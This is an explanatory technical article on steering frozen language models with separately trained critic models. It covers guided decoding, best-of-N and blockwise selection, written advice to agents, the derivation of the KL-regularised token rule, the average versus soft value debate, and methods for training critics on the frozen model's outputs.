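# Training separate critic models to guide frozen language models

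## What does it mean to guide a frozen model with a critic?

Critic guidance adapts a language model to a task while keeping the model frozen, meaning that its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change. A second model, the critic, is usually much smaller and learns to produce scores or comments that steer what the frozen model writes. A scoring critic returns a number, such as 0.8 for a half-written reply that will probably end politely. A written critic returns feedback in ordinary language, such as "look up the order number before replying", which is added to the frozen model's input.

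A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the next position. The loop runs until the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the frozen model, the probability of an answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of these single steps:

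$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The procedure for picking each token is called decoding. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey its many variants in *Beyond Tokens*. Greedy search always takes the most likely token, so it can miss a good continuation that starts with an unlikely one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. A critic can act on either the decoding procedure or the input, because neither is part of the model's weights.

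### Why not fine-tune?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples or rewards from a new task. This changes the weights and therefore the model's own probabilities, even on prompts unrelated to the task.

Often only the developer can change a model's weights. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that customers can use models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 only as a service, without access to the weights. Some developers fine-tune models on a customer's behalf, but OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve version. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

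Even developers who have a model's weights may find it too expensive to train them. The lecture slides *Controllable Generation* give 70 billion parameters as a size beyond which training every weight is unaffordable, and raise the question of whether a 3-billion-parameter evaluation model could guide the large one instead. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete copy of the model for each task. Developers can avoid this by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, for each task, so that many versions share one copy of the model.

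Fine-tuning can also damage a model's other abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) describe a mild case in *GeDi*. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on film reviews to write in a positive or negative tone on request. Given the opening of a book chapter, the model tended to turn it into a film review. When they instead used the same fine-tuned model as a critic to guide a larger, frozen GPT-2, the text still read like a book and took on the requested tone.

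Guidance can make a frozen model's text worse even though the weights don't change. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had GPT-2 complete Shakespeare's couplets with the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending. The unguided model never met all three conditions, a fine-tuned copy met them 21% of the time, and the guided model met them 44% of the time. However, an automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 for the unguided model to 0.44 with either guidance or fine-tuning.

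### Reward and value

Suppose a shop wants polite answers to the prompt "Tell a customer that the parcel is late". This example illustrates the terms used from here on.

- Prefix: the prompt together with the part of the answer written so far. Here, the prompt plus "Your parcel".
- Rollout: a completion sampled from a model for use as training or test data. From that prefix, one rollout might be "will arrive on Friday, and we are sorry for the delay."
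- Reward model: a model trained to score a finished answer, often from human comparisons of two answers. It might give the apologetic reply 0.9 and a curt "Your parcel is late." 0.1.
- Value function: the reward that an unfinished text will earn, on average, once the model completes it. If half the rollouts from "Your parcel" earn 0.9 and half earn 0.1, the value of the prefix is 0.5.
- KL divergence: a measure of how far the guided model's output distribution has moved from the frozen model's. If the frozen model splits the next token evenly between "is" and "will", and guidance shifts the split to 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 0.37. If guidance changes nothing, it is zero.

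Reward and value are easy to run together. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, keep them apart by paying a reward of zero at every token until the end token, and only then the full reward $r$. The value of a prefix is the expected size of that final payment:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\, r(x, y_{\le t}, z) \,\big]$$

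where $z$ is the rest of the answer. The average runs over the frozen model's own continuations, which makes value a forecast about one particular writer. A prefix containing a small arithmetic slip could have a high value under a model that usually catches its errors and a low value under a model that ploughs on.

To steer in mid-answer, a scoring critic needs to estimate value, because the reward has not arrived yet. Two of Yang and Klein's outputs show why. In a text meant to be about space, the guided model wrote "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list of words that defined the topic. A critic that checked only the words already present would have given the phrase no credit, but it led easily to "Earth", which was on the list. In one of the couplets, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, the guided model could have written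 "clear", but the rhyme would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth syllable.

A critic that estimates the value of a prefix can also score a candidate token. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* that adding a token to a prefix gives a longer prefix, so the token's score is the value of that longer prefix.

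The reward never captures everything people want from a text, so a model guided only towards politeness may drift into grovelling nonsense. The usual aim is therefore a high reward with a small KL divergence from the frozen model. The guidance strength $1/\eta$ sets the trade-off between the two, and at strength zero the frozen model's distribution is unchanged. Mudgal and colleagues measured divergence over whole answers and kept their comparisons below 10, because beyond that point models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

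### Three ways for a critic to act

A critic can be used for guided decoding, which adjusts the probabilities of the next token. At each position, the frozen model supplies the probabilities and the critic scores the candidate tokens. The decoding program then raises the probabilities of high-scoring tokens, lowers those of the others, and rescales them all to sum to one. This gives finer control than any other use of a critic, but it also calls the critic most often, at every token and usually for many candidates. Yang and Klein therefore scored only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

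The critic can also choose among texts that the frozen model has written unaided. In best-of-N, the frozen model samples N complete answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. An ordinary reward model is enough for this because every candidate is finished. Mudgal and colleagues also tried a blockwise version, in which the frozen model samples several continuations of a fixed number of tokens and the critic scores each resulting prefix. The program keeps the best block and repeats the process from there. Because the prefixes are unfinished, the critic has to estimate value, meaning the reward the finished answer is expected to get. The blockwise version reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples, and a user can start reading the first block before the rest of the answer is generated.

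The critic can also write advice into the frozen model's input. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps by calling tools and reading the results. Partway through a task, the critic takes the whole history as its prefix and writes an analysis with a suggestion for what to do next. The program appends this as a further message, and the frozen model continues from there. The advice affects the model's probabilities only by changing its input.

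A critic's score can only rank candidates that the frozen model has already proposed, whereas its advice can suggest an action that none of them contained. Advice also avoids the need to run several branches of a task in parallel, which is awkward when a step sends an email or changes a database. But advice helps only if the frozen model acts on it. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. Advice to look up the number fixes a real failure, while more detailed advice about the search may be correct and still change nothing. It is unsettled whether advice generally works better than scores. Polezhaev and colleagues say that their experiments do not show this, because a fair test would have to match the computing budgets.

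### What access each one needs

| What the frozen model's operator reveals | What a critic can do |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for the full vocabulary | Reweight any token, choose among candidates, write advice |
| Probabilities for the top few tokens | Reweight those few, choose among candidates, write advice |
| Text only | Choose among candidates, write advice |

Reweighting also requires the critic's scores to line up with the frozen model's tokens, so in the simplest designs, including those of Krause and colleagues and of Yang and Klein, both models must split text into tokens in the same way. Choosing block by block requires a service that allows a half-written answer to be continued. Best-of-N and written advice need only an ordinary request and its reply.

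Papers use the phrase "black-box model" for different levels of access. Han and colleagues use it for models whose weights are closed but whose output probabilities are available. Asawa and colleagues include services that return only text. A method designed for models that expose output probabilities may not work on a model with text-only access.

### From attribute classifiers to advisers

This work began with small classifiers for topic and tone. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 with either a list of topic words or a single trained layer. At each token, they computed which change to the model's internal activations would make the desired attribute more likely, nudged the activations that way several times, and then picked the token. The weights stayed fixed, but the method was slow and needed access to the model's internals. Krause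 and colleagues timed it at 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for the unguided model. Their own method, GeDi, took 0.095 seconds. It needed only the large model's output probabilities, which it adjusted by comparing how likely each next token was under a small model conditioned on the desired style and under the same small model conditioned on the opposite style. FUDGE then trained its classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, which effectively makes the classifier a value function for a reward of one or zero.

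The word "critic" comes from actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which an actor makes decisions and a critic learns to predict the reward that will follow, so that the actor can improve. When researchers train a language model this way, the model is the actor, and they normally discard the critic after training. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead freezes the language model, trains only the critic, and uses it to reweight tokens. Human judges rated this method's text closer to a given topic than FUDGE's in 53% of comparisons and FUDGE's closer in 32%, with the rest ties.

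These early experiments used models that are tiny by present standards, but critics that give written feedback now steer agents built on current models. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), Gandhi and colleagues report that small trained critics raised six coding agents' solve rates on software problems by 5.6% to 16.0%. Polezhaev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on the failures and successes of an agent of the same size, then used it without further training to guide Kimi K3, a far larger model. Kimi K3's success rate on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages rose from 39% to 51%.

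The gains in these results come more from training the adviser than from adding a second model. Agrawal and colleagues paired Gemini 3.7 Flash with an 8-billion-parameter adviser on a benchmark of multi-step tool use. Gemini completed 57.8% of the tasks alone, 56.1% with advice from the untrained adviser, and 67.8% with advice from the trained one.

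## How should a critic's score change the next token?

In guided decoding, the program multiplies the frozen model's probability for each candidate token by an exponential function of the critic's score before rescaling. With $s$ for the prefix, $z$ for a candidate token and $Q(s,z)$ for the critic's score of that token, the rule is

$$\pi(z \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z)/\eta}}{\sum_{z'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z' \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,z')/\eta}}$$

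The exponential comes from seeking a high reward while keeping the KL divergence small. Researchers agree on this form but have disagreed about what $Q$ should measure.

### Deriving the rule

Take a single choice among tokens whose scores are known. Leaving the prefix out of the notation, the objective is the expected score minus η times the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,Q(z) \;-\; \eta \sum_z \pi(z) \ln \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}$$

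A small η makes it cheap to move away from the frozen model, which is why the guidance strength is $1/\eta$. Since $Q(z) = \eta \ln e^{Q(z)/\eta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\eta \sum_z \pi(z) \ln \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{Q(z)/\eta}}$$

The denominators don't sum to one. Call their sum $Z$, and let $\pi^*(z) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{Q(z)/\eta}/Z$, which is a proper probability distribution. Then

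$$J(\pi) = \eta \ln Z - \eta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \pi^*$, the rule above, which gives the objective its maximum value of $\eta \ln Z$. Mudgal and colleagues prove their version this way, writing λ for $1/\eta$. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising under a constraint, which here is that the probabilities sum to one.

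In the parcel example, suppose the frozen model gives "is" and "will" a probability of 0.5 each after "Your parcel", and the critic scores "is" at 0.40 and "will" at 0.62. With η = 0.1, the multipliers are $e^{4} \approx 55$ and $e^{6.2} \approx 493$, so the new probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. The expected score is 0.60 and the divergence is 0.37, so $J = 0.60 - 0.037 \approx 0.56$. Keeping the original probabilities gives $J = 0.51$, and always writing "will" gives $J \approx 0.55$.

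Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the rescaling cancels it. If the frozen model gives a token zero probability, it stays at zero whatever its score. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing η by ten, so guidance strengths from papers with different reward scales aren't comparable.

### The same form from Bayes' rule

Yang and Klein arrived at a rule of this shape without any objective to maximise. They wanted text from the frozen model on condition that the finished text has some attribute $a$, such as formality. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token under that condition:

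$$P(z \mid s, a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\; P(a \mid s, z)$$

Their classifier estimates the last factor. Setting $Q = \ln P(a \mid s,z)$ and η = 1 in the exponential rule gives this formula. Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant could strengthen the control but would depart from Bayes' rule, and they left it out.

### What should Q measure?

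When a model makes only one choice, $Q$ is the reward for each option. For a token in mid-answer, Controlled Decoding (CD, by Mudgal and colleagues) and Value Augmented Sampling (VAS, by Han and colleagues) use the value function, written here as $Q_{\text{avg}}(s,z)$, which is the average reward when the frozen model finishes the text.

To see whether this is right, start from the objective for a whole answer, the expected reward of the answer minus η times the divergence over the answer. The derivation above works unchanged if whole answers take the place of tokens, so the ideal distribution over answers is

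$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\eta}$$

No program can sample from this directly, because the rescaling runs over every possible answer. But the formula does settle how an ideal writer would choose each token. The chance of writing $z$ after $s$ is the total weight of all answers that begin with $s$ and $z$, divided by the total weight of all answers that begin with $s$. Adding up the weights gives

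$$\pi^*(z \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, e^{r/\eta} \mid s, z \,\big]$$

and so the score that belongs in the exponent is

$$Q^*(s,z) = \eta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, e^{r/\eta} \mid s, z \,\big]$$

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument against CD and VAS, but derives the formula by working backwards from the last token. It credits the formula to earlier papers, the oldest from 2018. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives the same formula and adds that any other way of generating text falls short of the best achievable objective by η times its KL divergence from the ideal distribution.

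$Q^*$, usually called the soft value, is the highest expected reward that guidance can achieve after $z$, minus the KL penalty for that guidance. $Q_{\text{avg}}$ is the expected reward without guidance. Both are computed from the same rollouts of the frozen model but average them differently. If every completion after $z$ has the same reward, the two values are equal. Otherwise the soft value is higher, because later guidance can favor the better completions. Under weak guidance, the difference is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2η.

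### A correct theorem and an overstated one

Mudgal and colleagues' theorem is correct for the objective they state, which covers one token. The objective is to maximize the average reward, minus a KL penalty for that token alone, assuming the frozen model writes everything afterwards. They remark that this is more restrictive than an objective for the whole answer. In use, though, the program applies the rule at every token, so the frozen model never writes the rest unaided.

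The one-token solution still improves on the frozen model. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, treat the same maximisation as one step of policy improvement, the reinforcement learning procedure that uses scores for one way of acting to find a better one. They also note that the KL divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. With an exact critic, choosing each token by the average rule raises expected reward by at least the KL penalty it adds, so the guided model does at least as well as the frozen one on the whole-answer objective, though it can fall well short of the best possible result.

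Han and colleagues make the stronger claim that the average rule solves the whole-answer problem, in which the guided model maximises expected reward while keeping its divergence below a limit. Their proof correctly begins by writing the gain over the frozen model as an expectation over the prefixes that the guided model visits. It then differentiates with respect to the decision at a single position, as if nothing else depended on it. But changing an early token also changes which prefixes come up later, along with the rewards and KL divergence there.

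Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, works out what the average rule does to whole answers. Multiplying its token probabilities along an answer gives

$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(x,y) - V(x)}{\eta} - \sum_t \ln Z_t \Big)$$

where $V(x)$ is the frozen model's average reward on the prompt and $Z_t$ is the rescaling factor at token $t$, with each token's score measured relative to the average for its prefix. The first term is what the whole-answer solution calls for. The sum is an extra penalty, and the two distributions agree only if it is the same for every answer. $\ln Z_t$ is large where the choice of token makes a big difference to the expected reward, so the average rule marks down answers that pass through such critical points.

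*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) still presents the overstated version. It defines the whole-answer problem, then presents a token rule as the closed-form solution and describes the rule's score as the expected future reward.

### A choice between a safe branch and a risky one

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small tree. The model first goes left or right. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. The right branch leads to a second choice, where the frozen model gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so the average rule scores the left branch higher. But in a guided model, the critic would also steer the second choice, which this average ignores.

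Suppose the frozen model starts with equal odds, and set η = 0.1. The average rule gives the left branch a probability of

$$\frac{e^{0.1/0.1}}{e^{0.1/0.1} + e^{0.05/0.1}} \approx 0.62$$

The soft value of the left branch is also 0.1, because its reward never varies. That of the right branch is $0.1 \ln(0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95) \approx 0.70$. The probability of going left is now

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + 0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95} \approx 0.0025$$

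or about a quarter of one per cent. The gap opens as guidance gets stronger:

| η | Goes left, average rule | Goes left, soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 0.2% |

At η = 0.1, the average reward is 0.075 for the frozen model, 0.44 for the average rule and 0.997 for the soft value. The soft value has a larger divergence over the whole path than the average rule, 3.7 against 1.2, but still scores higher on the objective, 0.63 against 0.32. Zhou and colleagues prove that as η approaches zero, the average rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft value leads to the reward of 1.

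They also use the tree to argue that the average rule can have the higher divergence if the frozen model seldom goes left, but their calculation counts only the first choice. Reaching the good outcome on the right adds another $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ to the divergence, so over the whole path the average rule has the higher divergence only if the frozen model is more than twenty times as likely to go right as left. The tree shows that the average rule can miss a much better outcome, but not that the soft value always stays closer to the frozen model.

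### When the reward is one or zero

Many tasks have only two outcomes, such as a right or wrong answer to a maths problem, and for these the soft value tends to limit the divergence. If $p$ is the chance that the frozen model succeeds after writing the token $z$, the average rule multiplies the token's probability by $e^{p/\eta}$, and the soft value multiplies it by $1 + p\,(e^{1/\eta} - 1)$. A critic that estimates $p$ can be used with either rule.

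Suppose a reply about the parcel is scored only as polite or not, and the frozen model ends politely 40% of the time after "is" and 60% of the time after "will". If the frozen model is equally likely to write either word and η = 0.1, the average rule gives "will" a probability of 88%, while the soft value gives it 60%. Strong guidance later in the sentence will make the reply polite after either word, so there is little reason to favor "will" strongly now.

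As guidance gets stronger still, the average rule moves towards always choosing "will", whereas the soft value keeps the probability of "will" at 60%. Bayes' rule also gives 60%, because the two tokens' chances of success are in the ratio 40 to 60. Zhou and colleagues say that FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, does not solve the KL-regularised problem. That is true at a fixed η, but when the reward is either one or zero, FUDGE's formula is the limit of the correct solution as η approaches zero.

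In that limit, the guided model's answers are distributed like the frozen model's successful answers. With an exact critic, the divergence over the whole answer is at most $\ln(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the frozen model's success rate on the prompt. For a model that succeeds half the time, this bound is 0.69. The average rule has no such bound. At high strength it always picks the token with the best average, even where the differences are trivial, and the divergence adds up over the length of the answer.

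### Tests on maths problems

Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on 500 problems from MATH, a harder set from secondary-school competitions. The frozen models were Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the Q♯ critic had 1 billion parameters. The reward was one for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with a single sampled answer, and the KL divergence from the frozen model.

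| Test and frozen model | Unguided | CD rule (average) | Q♯ (soft value) | KL, CD rule | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was ahead in all four comparisons, but by small margins. The largest was 2.2 points on MATH, or eleven problems out of 500. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each problem and took the most common result, the lead ranged from 0.5 to 3.6 points. The difference in divergence is much clearer, since Q♯ diverged from the unguided models only a third to a half as much as the other rule did. On GSM8K with Llama 3, either rule produced most of the improvement over the unguided model, and the soft value mainly reduced the divergence.

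These numbers might reflect a poor choice of guidance strength for the CD rule, so Zhou and colleagues also varied the strength on held-out GSM8K problems. Q♯ was still more accurate at equal divergence. As they increased the strength, divergence under the CD rule rose sharply and accuracy eventually fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ changed more gradually. This fits the arithmetic for rewards of one or zero.

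The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the formula. The researchers note that Q♯ also differs from CD in how its critic learns. It fits the distribution of rewards instead of minimising squared error, and it gathers a second round of data with the guided model. In their ablations, which remove one design choice at a time, each of these added about one or two points on held-out problems, as much as Q♯'s entire accuracy lead over CD. A cleaner test would use the same critic's success probabilities in both formulas.

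CD and Q♯ did equally well on the star-graph puzzle, in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write the path to a given goal. The pretrained models had learned to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end. Both rules brought accuracy close to 100%. Once the first step is chosen, the outcome hardly varies, so the average reward and the soft value are nearly the same.

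In a later experiment, reported in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), CD gave Llama 3 8B no meaningful gain over the unguided model on a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. It didn't help to change the reward model, change the guidance strength, or double the critic's training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. The paper attributes this to the CD procedure itself, because ARGS, a rival method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished text, beat the unguided model. But ARGS doesn't use the soft value either, so the result is weak evidence about which $Q$ is right.

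### Where the soft value is harder to use

The average of $e^{r/\eta}$ depends heavily on rare, high rewards, especially when η is small. If we sample sixteen rollouts from the right branch of the tree, there is a 44% chance that none of them gets the reward, and the estimated soft value is then zero instead of 0.70. Zhang shows that an estimate computed directly from a few samples is too low on average. The plain average reward is easier to estimate, which is a practical reason to use the CD rule when rollouts are few or guidance is weak. A trained critic can improve on direct estimates from a few samples by learning from many similar prefixes, but Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for rewards of one or zero still weakens as the frozen model's chance of success shrinks.

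*PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the soft value when there is no reward model, only judgements about which of two answers is better. It replaces the reward with the log-odds that a completion beats the one the frozen model would write by always choosing its most likely token. The formula keeps the exponential average, but in practice *PITA* trains the critic to predict the average probability of winning and treats that number as if it were certain. This is the kind of simplification that Zhou and colleagues objected to in CD.

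The soft-value formula also assumes that the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. This holds for ordinary text generation, where the program just appends the token, but not for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results. Zhang gives a counterexample in which an agent has only one possible action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is one or zero. The true value is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the formula gives $0.1 \ln\big((1 + e^{10})/2\big) \approx 0.93$, because it applies the exponential average to the coin flip, as if guidance could influence the result. The fix is to compute the value backwards step by step, taking the exponential average over the model's tokens and a plain average over the tool's results.

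## How is a critic trained on the frozen model's own outputs?

A critic is trained on answers written by the frozen model and the rewards those answers received. Each finished answer provides a training label for every prefix inside it, so nobody has to judge individual tokens. Methods differ in how they turn the final reward into those labels and in which prefixes they train the critic on.

### From answers to labelled prefixes

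The developer first samples answers from the frozen model. Zhou and colleagues sampled 16 answers for each maths question in their training set. A reward model or an automatic check then scores each finished answer, and the training program splits the answer into its prefixes. In the simplest scheme, a 200-token answer gives 200 training examples, each labelled with the answer's final reward.

The critic usually starts as a small pretrained language model. Zhou and colleagues took a Llama model and replaced its last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, with a layer that outputs one number. Han and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter and the new layer. The output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so a single pass over an answer produces a prediction for every prefix.

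Beyond the first few tokens, a prefix seldom appears twice in the data, so it has one completion and one label. That label is a poor estimate of the prefix's value, since another completion might have ended differently. The critic can still learn the average because it trains on many similar prefixes with different outcomes, but this takes a lot of data. When Han and colleagues increased the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples, the critic's squared error on held-out prefixes fell from 0.852 to 0.676. They measured that error against the average reward of ten sampled completions per held-out prefix, which is a better estimate of value than a single training label.

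### Four ways to set the target

**Regression on the final reward.** Mudgal and colleagues call this method CD-FUDGE, after Yang and Klein's classifier. The critic $V_\theta$ predicts the final reward at every prefix, and the loss is the squared error:

$$\ell_F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

For a single prefix, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

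$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\theta - r)^2\big] = \big(V_\theta - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The critic cannot affect the variance, so it minimises the loss by predicting the average reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, on average, the gradient computed from sampled rewards equals the gradient that the true values would give. The proof assumes that the frozen model wrote the completions. If people or another model wrote them, the critic learns to predict the average reward of their completions instead.

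**An average over possible next tokens.** Mudgal and colleagues' own method, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value is the average of the values one token later. The target for an unfinished prefix is

$$v_t = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\; V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}, z)$$

and only at the end token is it the actual reward. The critic therefore learns mostly from its own predictions, which reinforcement learning researchers call bootstrapping. The target doesn't depend on which token the writer happened to choose, so the training text can come from any source. In exchange, the developer needs the frozen model's probabilities throughout training, and the targets keep shifting as the critic changes.

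**TD(λ).** Han and colleagues train VAS with a standard mixture of these two ideas, called temporal-difference learning. They compute the target backwards from the end of a sampled answer:

$$G_t = (1-\lambda)\,V_\theta(x, y_{\le t+1}) + \lambda\,G_{t+1}$$

with the reward as the target and value of the complete answer. At λ = 1, every prefix gets the final reward, as in CD-FUDGE. At λ = 0, the target is the critic's prediction one token later, but only for the token that was sampled, whereas CD-Q averages over all of them.

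Han and colleagues set λ to 0.95 for most tasks and 0.98 for tool use. The weight on the final reward shrinks with every token left to write. With 100 tokens left, the reward makes up 0.6% of the target at λ = 0.95 and 14% at 0.98. The rest comes from the critic's predictions at later prefixes, so the reward influences the start of a long answer mostly through those predictions.

**Cross-entropy on the outcome.** In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues train the critic to predict the distribution of rewards instead of their average. For a reward of one or zero, the distribution is a single probability $p$, and the loss is

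$$\ell = -r\ln p - (1-r)\ln(1-p)$$

For graded rewards, they divide the reward range into bins, and the loss is the negative log of the probability the critic gave to the correct bin. The labels are still final rewards from the frozen model's completions, so there is no bootstrapping.

Zhou and colleagues point out that squared error implicitly assumes that rewards scatter around their average in a bell curve of constant width. This is false for right-or-wrong rewards, which vary most when success is 50% likely and hardly at all when it is nearly certain. The soft value also depends on the full distribution of rewards. If one prefix always earns 0.3 and another earns 1 in three cases out of ten and 0 otherwise, a critic trained with squared error gives both a value of 0.3. A critic with reward bins can represent the difference, and at η = 0.1 the soft values are 0.30 and 0.88. The same critic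 works for any η, so the operator can choose the guidance strength after training.

### One prefix with ten completions

Suppose the frozen model is partway through a maths problem and writes "add" next with probability 0.6 or "multiply" with probability 0.4. Of ten completions, six continue with "add", of which one is correct, and four continue with "multiply", of which two are correct. The critic currently predicts a success rate of 0.2 after "add" and 0.5 after "multiply". The table shows the label each method gives the prefix, assuming for TD(λ) that only two tokens remain.

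| Method | Label if correct | Label if wrong | Average label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| CD-Q | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.95 | 0.96 or 0.975 | 0.01 or 0.025 | 0.301 |
| Q♯, cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

CD-Q gives all ten completions the same label, which removes the noise. The label is slightly too high at first because the critic predicts 0.2 for "add", while the actual success rate is one in six, or 0.17. Once the prediction falls to 0.17, the label falls to 0.30.

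Squared error and cross-entropy are minimised by the same prediction here but penalise errors differently. If the right value is 0.30, predictions of 0.01 and 0.59 have the same squared error. Cross-entropy penalises 0.01 about four and a half times as much as 0.59, measured by how far each loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. This suits guided decoding with the soft value, which under strong guidance multiplies a token's probability by roughly its chance of success. Predicting 0.01 would make a useful token's probability relative to other tokens thirty times too low, while predicting 0.59 would make it only about twice as high as it should be.

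Ten completions also give only a rough estimate of a single prefix's success rate. If three of the ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%.

### Which target works best?

The evidence for CD-Q over CD-FUDGE depends on the task. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded long replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions of length were much noisier than CD-Q's. CD-FUDGE also did much worse at choosing among blocks of text, where CD-Q matched best-of-N. On human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the two critics picked the preferred reply about equally often (63.1% and 62.9% of the time). An ordinary reward model picked it 70.9% of the time, so neither method had learned this harder reward well.

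Han and colleagues found that an intermediate λ worked better than either extreme, although they tested the extremes on different tasks. On summaries, λ = 0 was slightly worse than their usual setting. On dialogue, a critic trained with λ = 1 led to lower reward than VAS at the same KL divergence.

Zhou and colleagues compared several training choices on held-out questions, using Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B for MATH. The table gives the gain in percentage points from each choice.

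| Choice | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Every prefix in a completion instead of only the first | +1.8 | +2.9 |
| Outcome distribution instead of squared error | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| One candidate token at a time instead of the whole vocabulary | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Two rounds of data instead of one | +1.2 | +1.1 |

Training on every prefix helped most, even though prefixes from the same completion share an outcome and so are far from independent. It also adds almost no computation, because the critic makes all the predictions in one pass. The other gains are smaller, and the paper gives no error bars for them.

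### When guided text leaves the training data

During guidance, a critic trained only on the frozen model's answers has to score text that the model would seldom write. Suppose the critic favours apologies in replies about late parcels. Guidance then produces prefixes with two or three apologies in a row, which rarely occur in the training data. The critic may score these prefixes badly even if it is accurate on ordinary replies, and stronger guidance produces more of them. Adding more ordinary replies to the training data would do little to correct these errors.

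Q♯ collects a second round of data from the places that guidance reaches:

1. The program picks a random position in the answer.
2. The guided model writes up to that position.
3. The frozen model writes the rest, without guidance.
4. The program scores the answer and labels the prefixes from the switch onwards.
5. Zhou and colleagues add these examples to the first round's and train a new critic from scratch on both.

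The frozen model has to finish the answer because a prefix's soft value is defined by the frozen model's unguided completions, regardless of which model generated the prefix. The guided model only affects which prefixes the critic is trained on. Prefixes that end before the switch to the frozen model get no label, since guidance influenced the text that followed them.

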